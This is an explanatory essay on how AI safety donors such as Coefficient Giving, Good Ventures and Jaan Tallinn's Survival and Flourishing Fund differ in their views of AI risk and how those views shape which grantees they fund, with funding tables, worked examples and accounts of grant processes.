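# How AI safety donors with different views of the risk divide grantees among themselves

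## The main donors and the question of matching

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, which many people in the field think could include human extinction. Some of this work happens inside AI companies. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits, universities and small independent projects, which rely on donations because most have nothing to sell. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to two research groups of the early 2000s and a small cohort of private donors. The large donors are still few, but together they now give hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

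These donors disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon it could come and what would prevent it, and so do the people who ask them for money. One question is whether donors and grantees match by view, with the most worried donors funding the most worried groups. Another is whether a group that speaks bluntly about extinction gains money from some donors and loses it from others. Answering these questions requires establishing who the donors are, how large each one is, and what it means for a donor and a grantee to share a view.

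### Who pays and who decides

A grant is money given to an organisation or person for a purpose, with no repayment or ownership stake in return. The donor provides the money, and a grantmaker finds projects, investigates them and decides or recommends which ones to fund, usually with someone else's money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post from May 2026, dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, but there were too few grantmakers to direct it.

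At Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field, staff choose which grants to make with the donors' money. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away so far, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Grant decisions are made fairly low in the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from early September 2026, describes a process in which a typical grant needs active sign-off from just one person besides its main investigator. A grant may therefore reflect two employees' views of AI rather than Moskovitz's, within whatever limits the donors set.

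Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and older grant records use that name. In its December newsletter, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name better suited a funder and adviser that works with many donors. That description has some basis. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy similarly advises rich donors and moves most of its money through recommendations.

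In other arrangements, the donor has less direct control over who gets the money. A pooled fund collects gifts from many people and lets a small team decide how to spend them. The usual example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mainly to individuals and new projects. A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and chooses how to spend it. Two regrantors on the funding platform Manifund, Gavin Leech and Austin Chen, paid for a $100,000 feature film about humanity gradually losing its power to machines. Leech gave $97,000 and Chen $3,000, and each posted their reasons publicly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which spends mainly the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses outside evaluators and software to work out its grants. A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, offers the same kind of procedure to several funders at once, without requiring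 them to commit money in advance.

### How much each donor gives

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026 for people seeking or giving money, has the most convenient set of totals. Many of its numbers are guesses, as disclosed in its footnotes, and some of the guesses are much better than others.

| Donor or adviser | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
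| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 2025 adds up public grants from two of its funds; unpublished grants are missing |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 doubles the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Guess based on a $1bn plan for all its causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 from a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35m | $30m | 2025 covers all causes; 2026 is the middle of a planned $20–40m |
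| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | First round of a new platform |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2025 from a programme announcement; 2026 is an estimate |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | 2026 doubles the first half-year |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m | A LinkedIn post about plans |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $10m a year | same | $30m raised over three years; spending unreported |
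| LTFF | about $3m a year | same | No recent payout report |

On these figures, the group gave about $554 million in 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. For 2026, the total is roughly $1.8 billion and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 56%.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends almost entirely on two uncertain figures, so it may not mean that the field is becoming less dependent on one source. Longview's running total for AI rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin assumes an equal rise in the second half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants when the bulletin appeared. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. If the foundation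 is excluded and only the money Longview had moved by June is counted, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 73%, about the same as the year before.

Coefficient Giving's own figures differ from the bulletin's. In its September post, it put its AI commitments at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Using $351 million lowers its 2025 share only slightly, to about 70%. It counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, so its AI figures are not directly comparable with those for the OpenAI Foundation's broader programme. It also reports commitments, which are more uneven over time than spending. The research group Epoch AI, for example, will use its $68 million renewal over three years. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about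 as much as in all of 2025. Berger had warned in the Coefficient Giving letter in March that AI giving might not grow dramatically this year, which suggests that the forecasts in the table are not very reliable.

The field's funding looks less concentrated when the money is traced to its original donors, or when grants are counted instead of money. If Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 had the same mix of donors as its grants in general, Good Ventures supplied around four-fifths of them. The largest single fortune would then account for about 58% of the field's money, rather than the 72% that Coefficient Giving granted. The bulletin gives the number of grants made in 2025 by four funders. Coefficient Giving made 226, Manifund 234, SFF 89 and Schmidt Sciences 27, so Coefficient Giving made 39% of the total. Funding is much less concentrated for someone seeking a first small grant than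 for someone trying to run a laboratory.

SFF is small by comparison, and smaller than its reputation might suggest. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million round went to AI, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and other causes. The AI portion is about 5% of the field's money for 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, is four times the top of the range SFF planned for all of 2026.

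An October 2026 map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of the AI safety movement, adds up nearly $3 billion and attributes about 71% of it, some $2.1 billion, to Coefficient Giving. That share is close to the bulletin's 72% for 2025, but the match does little to confirm either figure because the two percentages cover different sets of grants. Weiss-Blatt mixes grants already made with projections of grants to come, and her total exceeds the bulletin's figure for 2026 by more than a billion dollars. She also decides where the field's boundary lies, and a critic has some interest in a large total. Fortune (2025) described an earlier map of hers as including hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs. These concerns don't make the map wrong, and every reasonable count of dollars based on the published figures puts Coefficient Giving's share above half.

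These totals miss some money and may count other money twice. The bulletin has no row for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. AI companies also fund outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Astralis Foundation's joint call with Macroscopic, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers around $10 million, which a tally could mistakenly credit in full to both.

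The ranking could also change soon. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whose estimate Smith reports, expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, with Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the main channels. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, noted that Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving is a modelled projection that nobody has committed to. Anthropic has since listed, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would shrink SFF and Coefficient Giving at the same time, however differently the two men see the risk.

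### The parts of a risk view

A view of AI risk has at least three parts: the probability of catastrophe, its timing, and a belief about what would help. People in the field often sum up their outlook with the probability alone, which is a poor way to predict grants. Roughly, the good a grant does is the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that danger still ahead when the work is finished, times the fraction of the remaining danger that the work removes.

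Two hypothetical donors, Ada and Boris, both put the risk from AI at 20%. Each has $10 million and two proposals to choose from. One is a research programme that would take five years and then remove 1% of whatever risk remained. The other is a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI, which would remove 0.5% of the total risk and is assumed, for simplicity, to work at once. Ada and Boris agree on all of this and differ only about the timing of the risk.

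Ada and Boris both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. They also agree that the research would remove 1% of the danger that comes after the next five years, and that the campaign would remove 0.5% of all the danger. Ada thinks four-fifths of the danger falls within the next five years. She estimates that the research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points (20% × 0.2 × 1%) and the campaign by 0.1 points (20% × 0.5%), so she funds the campaign. Boris thinks only a tenth of the danger comes that soon. His estimate for the campaign is also 0.1 points, but his estimate for the research is 0.18 points (20% × 0.9 × 1%), so he funds the research.

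Suppose Boris also believes that a loud campaign would provoke a backlash and raise the danger by 0.2%. The campaign is then worth minus 0.04 points to him, and he would refuse to fund it even with money to spare. This is a stronger disagreement than a difference in ranking, because a larger budget would not reduce it.

If both donors tripled their probability to 60%, every figure would triple and neither would change their mind. In this model, the probability determines how much a donor gives to AI safety instead of, say, malaria prevention, but not which AI project they choose. Berger told Smith that his organisation first took up AI because of "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is a reason to spend heavily without expecting disaster. In practice, the parts of a risk view are less independent than they are in the model. Someone who puts the probability at 90% usually does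 so because they think time is short or the technical problem is very hard, so the number gives some indirect information about the rest of their view.

The groups themselves disagree over remedies. Fortune contrasts organisations that call for heavy regulation or a pause with others, such as Open Philanthropy, that favour technical research.

### What grant records could show

Grant records show what donors paid for, and grantees' public statements show how alarmed they were willing to sound. Neither shows what donors or grantees privately believed, and a group may sound less worried to suit a donor or more worried to suit a crowd. Any test that uses grant records therefore has to be about alarm, meaning how severe and urgent a group publicly says the risk is. Four hypotheses seem worth separating.

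Large donors may all favor more alarmed groups, since anyone who gives to AI safety already takes the danger seriously and urgency is a good reason to give now. If so, among groups of similar size doing similar work, the more alarmed should get more from every large donor, and a group that adopts a more alarmed tone should get larger grants from all of them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described the AI safety movement as something close to a single machine, which would produce roughly this pattern. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason), objected in Fortune that AI safety is far less unified.

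Alternatively, alarmed groups may receive less than comparable calm ones from every large donor, including SFF, and rely on small individual gifts. This could happen because grantmakers have reputations to protect with officials and scientists, and a grantee who predicts extinction on television can embarrass them.

If donors favour groups that share their level of alarm, the same public statement would attract money from Tallinn, for instance, and repel money from Good Ventures. Groups at the two extremes would share few large donors, with much more overlap among groups in the middle. A group that changed its tone would see its mix of donors change, perhaps with no change in its total income. But the donors in the table differ greatly in size, so a group that gains the favour of a $30 million programme and loses that of a $1 billion one has probably become poorer. In total income alone,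 this sorting would look the same as a general penalty on alarm, so telling the two apart requires a comparison donor by donor.

The remaining hypothesis is that donors choose grantees by some other trait that correlates with alarm. Method is an obvious candidate. Groups that demand a halt are mostly campaigners, so a donor who prefers research will appear to be avoiding alarm. Politics could have the same effect if the loudest groups have partisan allies whom a donor dislikes. Reputation could too, since Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost", and a group can be weird without being alarmed. Personal networks have also mattered from the start. Campos and Schiff recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor, who then became DeepMind's first investor.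 Thiel therefore backed both an institute worried about advanced AI and a company trying to build it.

If one of these other traits explains donors' choices, the gap between alarmed and calm groups should shrink or vanish among groups that share the trait. Unusual groups are the most informative, such as a laboratory whose leaders openly expect catastrophe or a campaign group that speaks mildly. If Coefficient Giving funds the alarmed laboratory but not the mild campaigners, method explains its choices better than alarm does. More than one hypothesis can be true, since a donor might care about both method and tone, and different donors might follow different rules.

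The records for such a test are improving, as Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database. But public records contain only the grants that donors made and chose to publish. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research and expects to keep declining many proposals, including good ones, so a group missing from its list may have been turned down, may never have applied, or may have gone unnoticed. The unpublished grants are a worse problem if, as seems likely, donors are most reluctant to publish the politically delicate ones. Grants from shared funds are also hard to interpret. Lightcone Commons started with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, so a grant from that pool is weak evidence of which of them the grantee resembles.

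## What the donors and their advisers believe about AI risk

Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures, differ in their views of AI risk, though less than one might expect. Both think AI is very dangerous and that the danger could arrive soon. They disagree mainly about whether to call for a halt and how confidently anyone should predict disaster.

### Tallinn and Moskovitz in their own words

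In late April 2026, Tallinn told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he avoids naming his "P(doom)" (slang for a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe) because he does not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say he thought humanity would be about 80% doomed if he gave up his work on AI risk and spent his time dancing. His actual estimate is presumably lower, since he must think his work does some good, but it would be much lower only if he thought he had a very large influence on the outcome. He put his timelines at "years, not decades", with a lot of uncertainty, and said he mostly defers to forecasters such as the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario report that he supported.

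Tallinn has long favoured restrictions. In July 2019 he was already discussing limits on large concentrations of computing power, in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. He told Manifold that the organisers set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. In 2025 the institute issued a statement against rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without broad support from scientists and the public. He says talking to legislators has achieved little under the current US administration, so he now wants to build public demand for rules. He also thinks campaigners should say what actually worries them, even if the public finds job losses easier to understand.

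Tallinn supports slowing AI development, but not necessarily every proposal for a halt. When an interviewer asked about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's push for an international treaty, he replied that the main thing missing was an international realisation of how much trouble everyone was in. He also keeps a public list of priorities for reducing extinction risk, linked in the notes to an earlier podcast episode, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*. One critic found that the list included legal liability, labelling rules, committees with a veto, certification of data centres, speed limits on development and a global off-switch, and thought most of these would put little pressure on AI companies. Tallinn agreed that the list, by then more than a year old, badly needed an update.

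In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025, Moskovitz recalled dismissing the danger of AI as "sci-fi" when he first gave money in circles close to the effective altruism community. Even when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, he thought such systems would never scale. He later reviewed his predictions and found they had been wrong. He now calls himself "pretty much a short timelines person" and expects "something pretty bad" to happen, though he gave no probability. When he predicted that several powerful AIs would coexist, he added "if we survive".

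Moskovitz was less enthusiastic about halting AI development. He said that some effective altruists want a pause, but that they are a particular subgroup and "I'm not on that letter". He said Eliezer Yudkowsky makes "a lot of very confident statements" and called Open Philanthropy's rhetoric more measured. He does want AI companies to move more slowly, partly because he thinks a serious accident would set back the companies and their customers, including Asana, the software firm he co-founded. He also seemed frustrated that most of the regulation his side had worked for had made no progress.

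Tallinn and Moskovitz are both concerned about AI risk and would like AI to be developed less hastily. Ada and Boris, the hypothetical donors of the previous section, chose different grants because they disagreed about timing. Tallinn and Moskovitz roughly agree about timing, so if they choose different grants, it is more likely because they disagree about what would help. Small donors can also choose grants based on what they think would help. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor argues that research may well fail to make superintelligent AI safe before it arrives, and therefore favours advocacy for a pause or slowdown.

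Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. In a January 2025 essay, he proposed that governments build the capacity for a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He preferred to start with legal liability and use the pause if liability proved too weak.

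### An adviser who expects disaster on his own reasoning

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, made a point similar to Moskovitz's remark about confident statements, but more carefully. In a forum comment around the end of 2024, he compared his view with two well-known slogans. Yudkowsky's is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz prefers a weaker version, in which everyone *probably* dies if someone builds it under anything like current conditions. Yudkowsky contrasts both with the vaguer warnings common among effective altruists, and suspects that people choose the vague wording because it is acceptable in polite company.

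Muehlhauser replied that his "inside view" since 2010 had been almost the same as Mowshowitz's. He thought that superintelligence, if someone built it in circumstances much like today's, would probably kill everyone or leave people with very little power over their future. He was speaking for himself, and added that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view.

An inside view is the conclusion someone reaches by working through the arguments themselves. An all-things-considered view also takes into account how often similar arguments have turned out right and what other informed people think. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning leads her to a 70% chance of catastrophe, while the estimates of colleagues she respects average 20%. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her all-things-considered estimate is 45%. She can therefore find no mistake in the argument for catastrophe and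 still not consider catastrophe likely.

Muehlhauser's position is close to hers. For his all-things-considered view, he draws on several reference classes (groups of comparable past cases) and partly defers to many other people who have thought about the subject. This view is more agnostic than his inside view, and he said it had not consistently stayed above the threshold for "probably". He therefore attributed his difference from Yudkowsky mostly to standards of confidence, and less to social pressure. In his opinion, nobody can reasonably be so sure about the effects of poorly understood technologies in poorly understood future circumstances.

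He wrote that people who believe Yudkowsky's more confident version should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to useful action is a lack of political will. But he thought public argument, though it might be necessary, was a small part of the work and could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and AI failures had killed few people. He credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples, which he called arguable, included government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical research.

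One reply accepted the diagnosis about political will but drew nearly the opposite lesson. Its author guessed, without much confidence, that the quiet policy work had done more harm than good overall, because export controls had helped to drive an arms race between the United States and China and because people working out of sight often could not state their real motives. This disagreement seems more important for grantmaking than the one about probability, because both writers took extinction seriously but would still have ranked a campaign group and a discreet policy institute in opposite orders.

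Muehlhauser's standards of confidence also affect what he would fund. By his account, his colleagues were very uncertain about how large the risk was, when it would arise, which dangers were worst and what would reduce them. As a result, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocating specific measures. Someone with the same inside view who trusted it more would have more reason to act on it and less reason to pay for more information.

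### How widely the field disagrees

A February 2026 survey gives a rough measure of the disagreement. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 people who consented. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 answered 70% or higher.

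Some of this spread comes from the wording of the question, which covered all causes. One respondent was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. So two people who expect much the same future could give quite different numbers.

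Survey respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy) sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. The correlation was only −0.25, however, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. A donor who knew only an applicant's P(doom) would therefore know very little about the applicant's timelines.

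Timing was more closely related to priorities. Respondents who expected this kind of AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. Attendees put advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States at the top of the list of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen options. The question was about additional resources, and research already receives a lot of money, so its low rank does not mean attendees thought it was useless. The ranking does suggest that support for advocacy extends well beyond the people who think doom is most likely.

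Critics of the survey objected that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion. One guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and complained that attendees had read memos promoting certain priorities before they answered. The organiser largely accepted the point about selection but thought the memos had less influence, because attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five other clusters: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the activist group Pause AI, academic machine learning, researchers who study social and multi-agent risks, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented.

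If the objection is right, the spread is probably wider than the survey found. Pause AI's supporters would add more people at the top of the range, and academics would probably add more at the bottom. An earlier forecasting tournament asked participants, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction), how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. Excluding the few who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The summit figures are better read as the range among people a large funder might consult than among everyone who has studied the question.

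### Differences inside each donor's circle

The published survey results do not group respondents by employer or funder, so nobody can use them to compare disagreement within a donor's staff with disagreement between donors. Individual statements are weaker evidence, but they suggest the internal differences are large. Berger gives disaster a "low probability", while Muehlhauser, in the same organisation, holds the inside view that superintelligence would probably end in disaster. The two statements are compatible, since Muehlhauser's assumes that someone builds superintelligence under present conditions, but they would give an applicant very different impressions of how worried the organisation is. Muehlhauser also reported plenty of disagreement among the AI staff about which grants were good enough to recommend.

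The views of Tallinn's advisers are just as mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve evaluators, or "recommenders", in the 2025 round. Two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that ever more powerful AI has put humanity on a path to literal extinction, and he wants a worldwide freeze on the technology. Other recommenders sat on tracks devoted to fairness and freedom, so the round was not decided only by people who agreed with Soares.

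Mowshowitz was also a recommender, on the freedom track. His slogan is nearly identical to Muehlhauser's inside view, though Mowshowitz evaluated grants for Tallinn and Muehlhauser for an organisation funded mostly by Moskovitz. Views on the probability of catastrophe therefore seem to differ at least as much within each donor's circle as between the two. The circles differ more clearly on halting AI. Tallinn has publicly backed a pause and some of his recommenders want much more, while Moskovitz has kept his distance from the idea. This comparison relies on a few people who chose to speak, and quieter staff may hold views closer to the average.

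These internal differences matter because Coefficient Giving's staff make most of the choices. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, although it can decline Coefficient Giving's recommendations. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna recall in *Our Story* that she took the lead at the foundation from the start, and Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) likewise describes her as guiding the couple's giving. Moskovitz's interviews are therefore an incomplete guide to what the couple would approve.

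Moskovitz told Stratechery that he used to get drawn into disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to pursue his side of the argument. If so, their views probably prevailed by default in many cases, and grants from before 2025 are a better guide to their beliefs than to his. His influence may have grown since he stepped down as Asana's chief executive that year, partly to take a more direct role in his giving.

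Tallinn also delegates, but only for part of his money. He has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's list of grants. SFF's grants reflect both his views and those of a changing group of recommenders, so his other gifts may be better evidence of what he wants.

### What their AI investments could explain

Tallinn and Moskovitz have both put money into companies whose work worries them. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, which Moskovitz joined. Moskovitz was also an early donor to OpenAI and is an observer on Anthropic's board. Tallinn told Manifold that he turned down a seat on that board because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz said the tension between funding safety and helping to create dangerous capabilities was "super real", and that he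 did not feel he had resolved it.

Tallinn has defended his investments in more detail. His rough policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders can easily raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly. The investments are therefore a kind of hedge, since they pay off in the futures where he most wants money to give. He accepts that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if catastrophe comes very soon, he may not have time to turn them into grants.

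Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn called the criticism of his own policy fair and said that worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate at the time. He still did not think it was obvious that the world would be better if he had not invested.

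These holdings cannot easily explain why Tallinn supports a pause and Moskovitz does not, because both men invested in Anthropic. A real pause would probably lower the value of Tallinn's shares, so his position goes against his financial interest. The holdings could explain attitudes the two men share, such as a favourable view of Anthropic. In April, Tallinn praised the company for holding back its Mythos model as an example of self-restraint. He may be right, and people with no shares said similar things, but this is the sort of judgement Dai was worried about. If the bias affects grants, it should disadvantage groups that attack Anthropic more than groups that attack AI development in general.

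Investments have a clearer effect on how much a donor can give. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, against a commitment of $42 million. He had set the commitment at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of Ether, Ethereum's currency, which was $2,100. Had that price been half as high, the commitment would have been $21 million, however worried he was about AI. A change in the size of a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round is therefore poor evidence that Tallinn has changed his mind about the risk.

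## How Coefficient Giving chooses grantees

Coefficient Giving's staff choose most grantees, so a group that wants Moskovitz and Tuna's money has to persuade an employee first. That employee's view of AI risk can affect the result at several points. The donors' preferences can too, though they seem to matter mostly before anyone formally asks the donors to pay.

### From first contact to payment

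A grant usually starts when an investigator, the staff member who will look into a project and argue for it, finds a promising group. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator first talks with the group and, if interested, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves a full investigation. Investigators often skip the note for renewals and for people who answered an open call. Some senior staff also have a small budget for grants outside the standard process.

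The investigator's view of the risk probably matters most at the start, because it affects whom they think of calling. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may never look for promising doctoral students, and nobody keeps a record of the people an investigator did not call.

Open calls let in applicants whom no investigator would have thought of. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' own policies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Public campaigning was not on the list, although staff promised to consider exceptional proposals outside it. Applicants first filled out a form meant to take at most an hour. Staff assessed it mainly on whether the project could plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe and on the applicant's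 track record and "strategic judgment".

Coefficient Giving defines strategic judgment as making careful decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, reasoning openly and paying attention to scale. An investigator who expects a campaign for a halt to backfire could sincerely conclude that its organiser has poor judgment. The organiser would probably never find out, since staff planned to give no feedback on most of these forms. The call did say that many strong applicants would disagree significantly with most of the AI staff, but also that knowing the funder's general perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances.

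One critic of this approach had led a group that lobbied Congress on AI. Before that, the critic spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see how many points each achievement would earn. The critic complained that the large AI safety funders had no such scoring system, so grantmakers could unknowingly favour whatever appealed to them. A points system would make that harder, but someone would still have to decide how many points to give each achievement, such as a meeting with a senator.

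A full investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex grants and those lasting several years usually take four to six months. The investigator then makes a detailed case to a manager and senior leaders, though for a typical AI grant one colleague's active sign-off is now enough. Staff judge each grant against a funding bar, the least good per dollar that they will accept. In his March letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger called this approach relatively "strategy-agnostic", since staff should fund anything that clears the bar, whatever plan it belongs to. But staff can only estimate how much good an AI safety grant will do, and their estimates depend on their views of the risk.

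Open Philanthropy's late 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes one way this happens. Muehlhauser wrote there that he often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would make catastrophe more or less likely. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative.

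He illustrated it with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. He then kept the 40% chance of success but split the other 60% into a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit fell to 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), or $50,000 per unit.

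Suppose the funding bar is one unit of benefit for every $40,000. The grant that can do no harm meets the bar, but the one with a 20% chance of harm doesn't. A grantmaker who put the chance of harm at only 5% would expect 35 units, at about $28,600 each, and fund a project that a colleague had rejected. Boris, in the earlier example, refused to fund a halt campaign for much the same reason.

Once senior staff have approved a grant, Coefficient Giving formally recommends it to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which makes legal checks and may decline. More than 99.5% of grants that reached this point eventually received their money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Donors could therefore have refused fewer than about one in 400. If donors' dislikes affect who gets funded, they must do so earlier, while staff are deciding what to investigate.

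### The 2019 grant to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful early case because it was and still is among the most pessimistic groups in the field. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant for MIRI's general support. The money was for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), along with a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

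Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant's investigator, where one would expect a staff member. The committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in earlier grants. The total of $2,652,500 includes money it added in November 2019. The grant page does not break the total down by committee member or project, so readers cannot tell how far the members disagreed.

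Under this method, a sceptic can lower a grant without blocking it. If the five members of a committee would give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $6 million, and they take the average, MIRI gets $2.6 million. Under the standard process, the member who would give nothing could block the grant if they were the manager who had to approve it. Combining judgments therefore probably helps groups that divide opinion.

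The new money added to the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy had recommended in October 2017. While the two grants overlapped, they gave MIRI about $2.6 million a year. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $7.7 million. MIRI's pessimism did not disqualify it then. But these grants paid for research and training, whereas MIRI now pushes for an international treaty to stop superintelligence. If Good Ventures would no longer fund MIRI, this change in its work could explain that just as well as its pessimism could.

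### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it dropped made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. One critic estimated that it gave about $600 million a year, which would put the dropped funding under $30 million. Good Ventures said that its leaders were overextended and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

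The announcement did not list the areas. Berger gave one example of a possible new area that Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. People on the Effective Altruism Forum added wild animals, invertebrates and parts of the rationalist community, a network centred on the website LessWrong, where much early discussion of AI risk took place.

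Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the discussion that followed, in comments that no longer carry his name. He objected to being told that he was only managing public relations. Controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, he said, which he had less of to spare than money. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He also complained that rationalists make room for fringe opinions by habitually judging an idea separately from the people and views associated with it.

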